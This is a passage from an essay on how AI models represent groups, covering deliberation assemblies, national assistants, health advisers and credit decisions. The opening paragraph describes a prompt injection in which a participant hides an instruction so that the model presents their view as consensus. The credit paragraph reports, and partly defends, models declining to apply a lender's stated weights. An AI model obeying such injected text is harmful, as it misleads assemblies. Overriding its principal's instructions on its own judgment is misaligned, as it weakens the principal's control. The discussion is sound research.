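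A participant may also hide an instruction to the model in their contribution, for example to describe their own opinion as the consensus. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks with data from a British deliberation in 2023 and found that reasoning made models more resistant. Organisers could let members read all the contributions alongside the draft, so they can notice when one has had too much influence.

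### A national assistant

When a government presents an assistant as the people's own, it makes a claim about belonging, so the symbolic view should apply. The assistant stands for the people, who are also its main audience. Evidence for that claim would be lasting acceptance of the assistant across regions and language groups. Nobody appears to have measured this for Diella, Latam-GPT or HUMAIN Chat.

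A typical failure is an assistant that the majority embraces but a minority doesn't see as its own. The minority can object if the press and politics are free, but they may have to keep using the assistant if it is the only convenient way to reach public services. Even wide acceptance is not a reason to trust the assistant's advice about medicines or to let it speak for the country in a negotiation.

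### When one system needs two views

A national assistant that answers health questions has to be both a symbol and a substantive representative. One solution is to let the public choose its name, voice and dialect while doctors are responsible for the medical content. The Lahore chatbot split these decisions in a similar way. But the Rajasthan experiment shows that voice and content are hard to separate, because people found the same wrong advice more convincing in a voice they liked.

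Wadhwa and colleagues suggest changing the tone to suit the situation. A chatbot could use stories when the guidance is clear and an official tone when a health worker needs to think more carefully. Another option is to use the official tone throughout, since neither the developer nor the chatbot can always tell in advance which advice is wrong. But health workers may dislike that tone and stop using the chatbot. Researchers could compare the two approaches by counting how many correct decisions health workers make over several months, including those who stop using the chatbot. Until then, the official tone seems the better choice where a mistake could be fatal.

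The descriptive and substantive views are easier to combine, because the first can inform the second. Developers who know that nearly a third of people see menstruation as a curse can design an advice system to respond kindly to the belief without repeating it as fact. If the health ministry also uses the system to estimate how common the belief is, the estimate should stay at 30%, even though the advice is meant to make the belief less common. Developers can keep the two tasks apart by labelling each output as a report of what people believe or as advice about what is true.

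### When a majority's values disadvantage a minority

Suppose a town asks a foreign company for a health adviser that reflects local values, and most residents believe that unmarried women should not learn about contraception. A defender of the majority can argue that the company has no authority to overrule the town. The company may also misunderstand local life, and if it offends people, the town may ban the adviser and leave the women without it. An opponent can reply that the town can't accept ignorance on a woman's behalf when she alone will live with the consequences. Fraser's standard of parity of participation supports this reply, since it rules out practices that subordinate some members of a group to others.

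A third answer is to change the reference population and ask the women, as Shahnawaz and colleagues did in Lahore. They also worked within the stigma, offering private access and respecting the women's religious ideas about modesty, instead of assuming that a chatbot could remove it. This reduces the conflict but does not end it, because women also disagree among themselves, and 30 students from one college can't represent their mothers or women in villages.

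The problem takes a different form in the German credit records, where the lender's past decisions gave an applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight (0.16) as length of time in a job (0.17), and gave foreign-worker status a weight of 0.13. Weller and Barkett found that language models gave less weight to sex and marital status and to foreign-worker status, and resisted adopting the lender's weights even when the prompt described them. If the model is the lender's delegate, this is disobedience. But the applicants bear the consequences of the lender's policy and never agreed to it, and discrimination law limits what a lender may tell any agent to do. Weller and Barkett therefore suggest using the same comparison to audit a policy when there is reason to think it unjust.

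Knowing how a system will be used can settle part of this dispute. A survey simulator should reproduce the majority's prejudice, because hiding it would mislead anyone trying to reduce it. A health adviser should give the woman accurate information, and can mention the disapproval she may face. An agent that writes for a group may argue for the majority's position, but it should not claim unanimity. In the water district, writing "the farmers oppose the charge" would leave out the 80 who support it, while "four in five farmers oppose the charge" would be true and just as useful to the association. It is still unclear what a company should do if the town will allow only an adviser that withholds the information. The company would have to choose between offering a worse service and offering none, and people who agree about the other cases could still disagree about this one.

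### The six uses compared

| Use | View that should govern | Evidence that would support the claim | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated survey respondents | Descriptive, matching the spread of answers | Accuracy on new questions, for each group and for combinations of answers, compared with a second human sample | Simulated people who know too much or are too alike |
| General assistant in many countries | Descriptive, covering the range of views; no representation for plain facts | People with opposing views in each country recognise their own view in the answers | A default stance that looks neutral |
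| Health or public-service adviser for one community | Substantive, with responsiveness to users | Better outcomes for users, who can tell good advice from bad | Repeating common false beliefs, or giving wrong advice in a trusted voice |
| Submission or negotiation for a group | Formalistic, with the model as a delegate | A record of instructions and approval, and priorities that match the group's | Fluent text or a deal that misses what members care about most |
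| Statement for a divided assembly | Descriptive for the draft, formalistic for its adoption | Separate ratings from each sizeable group, then a vote | A false consensus, or a draft that one participant has manipulated |
| National assistant offered as a people's own | Symbolic | Lasting acceptance across regions and language groups, after open criticism | Treating the majority's pride or high usage as everyone's acceptance |
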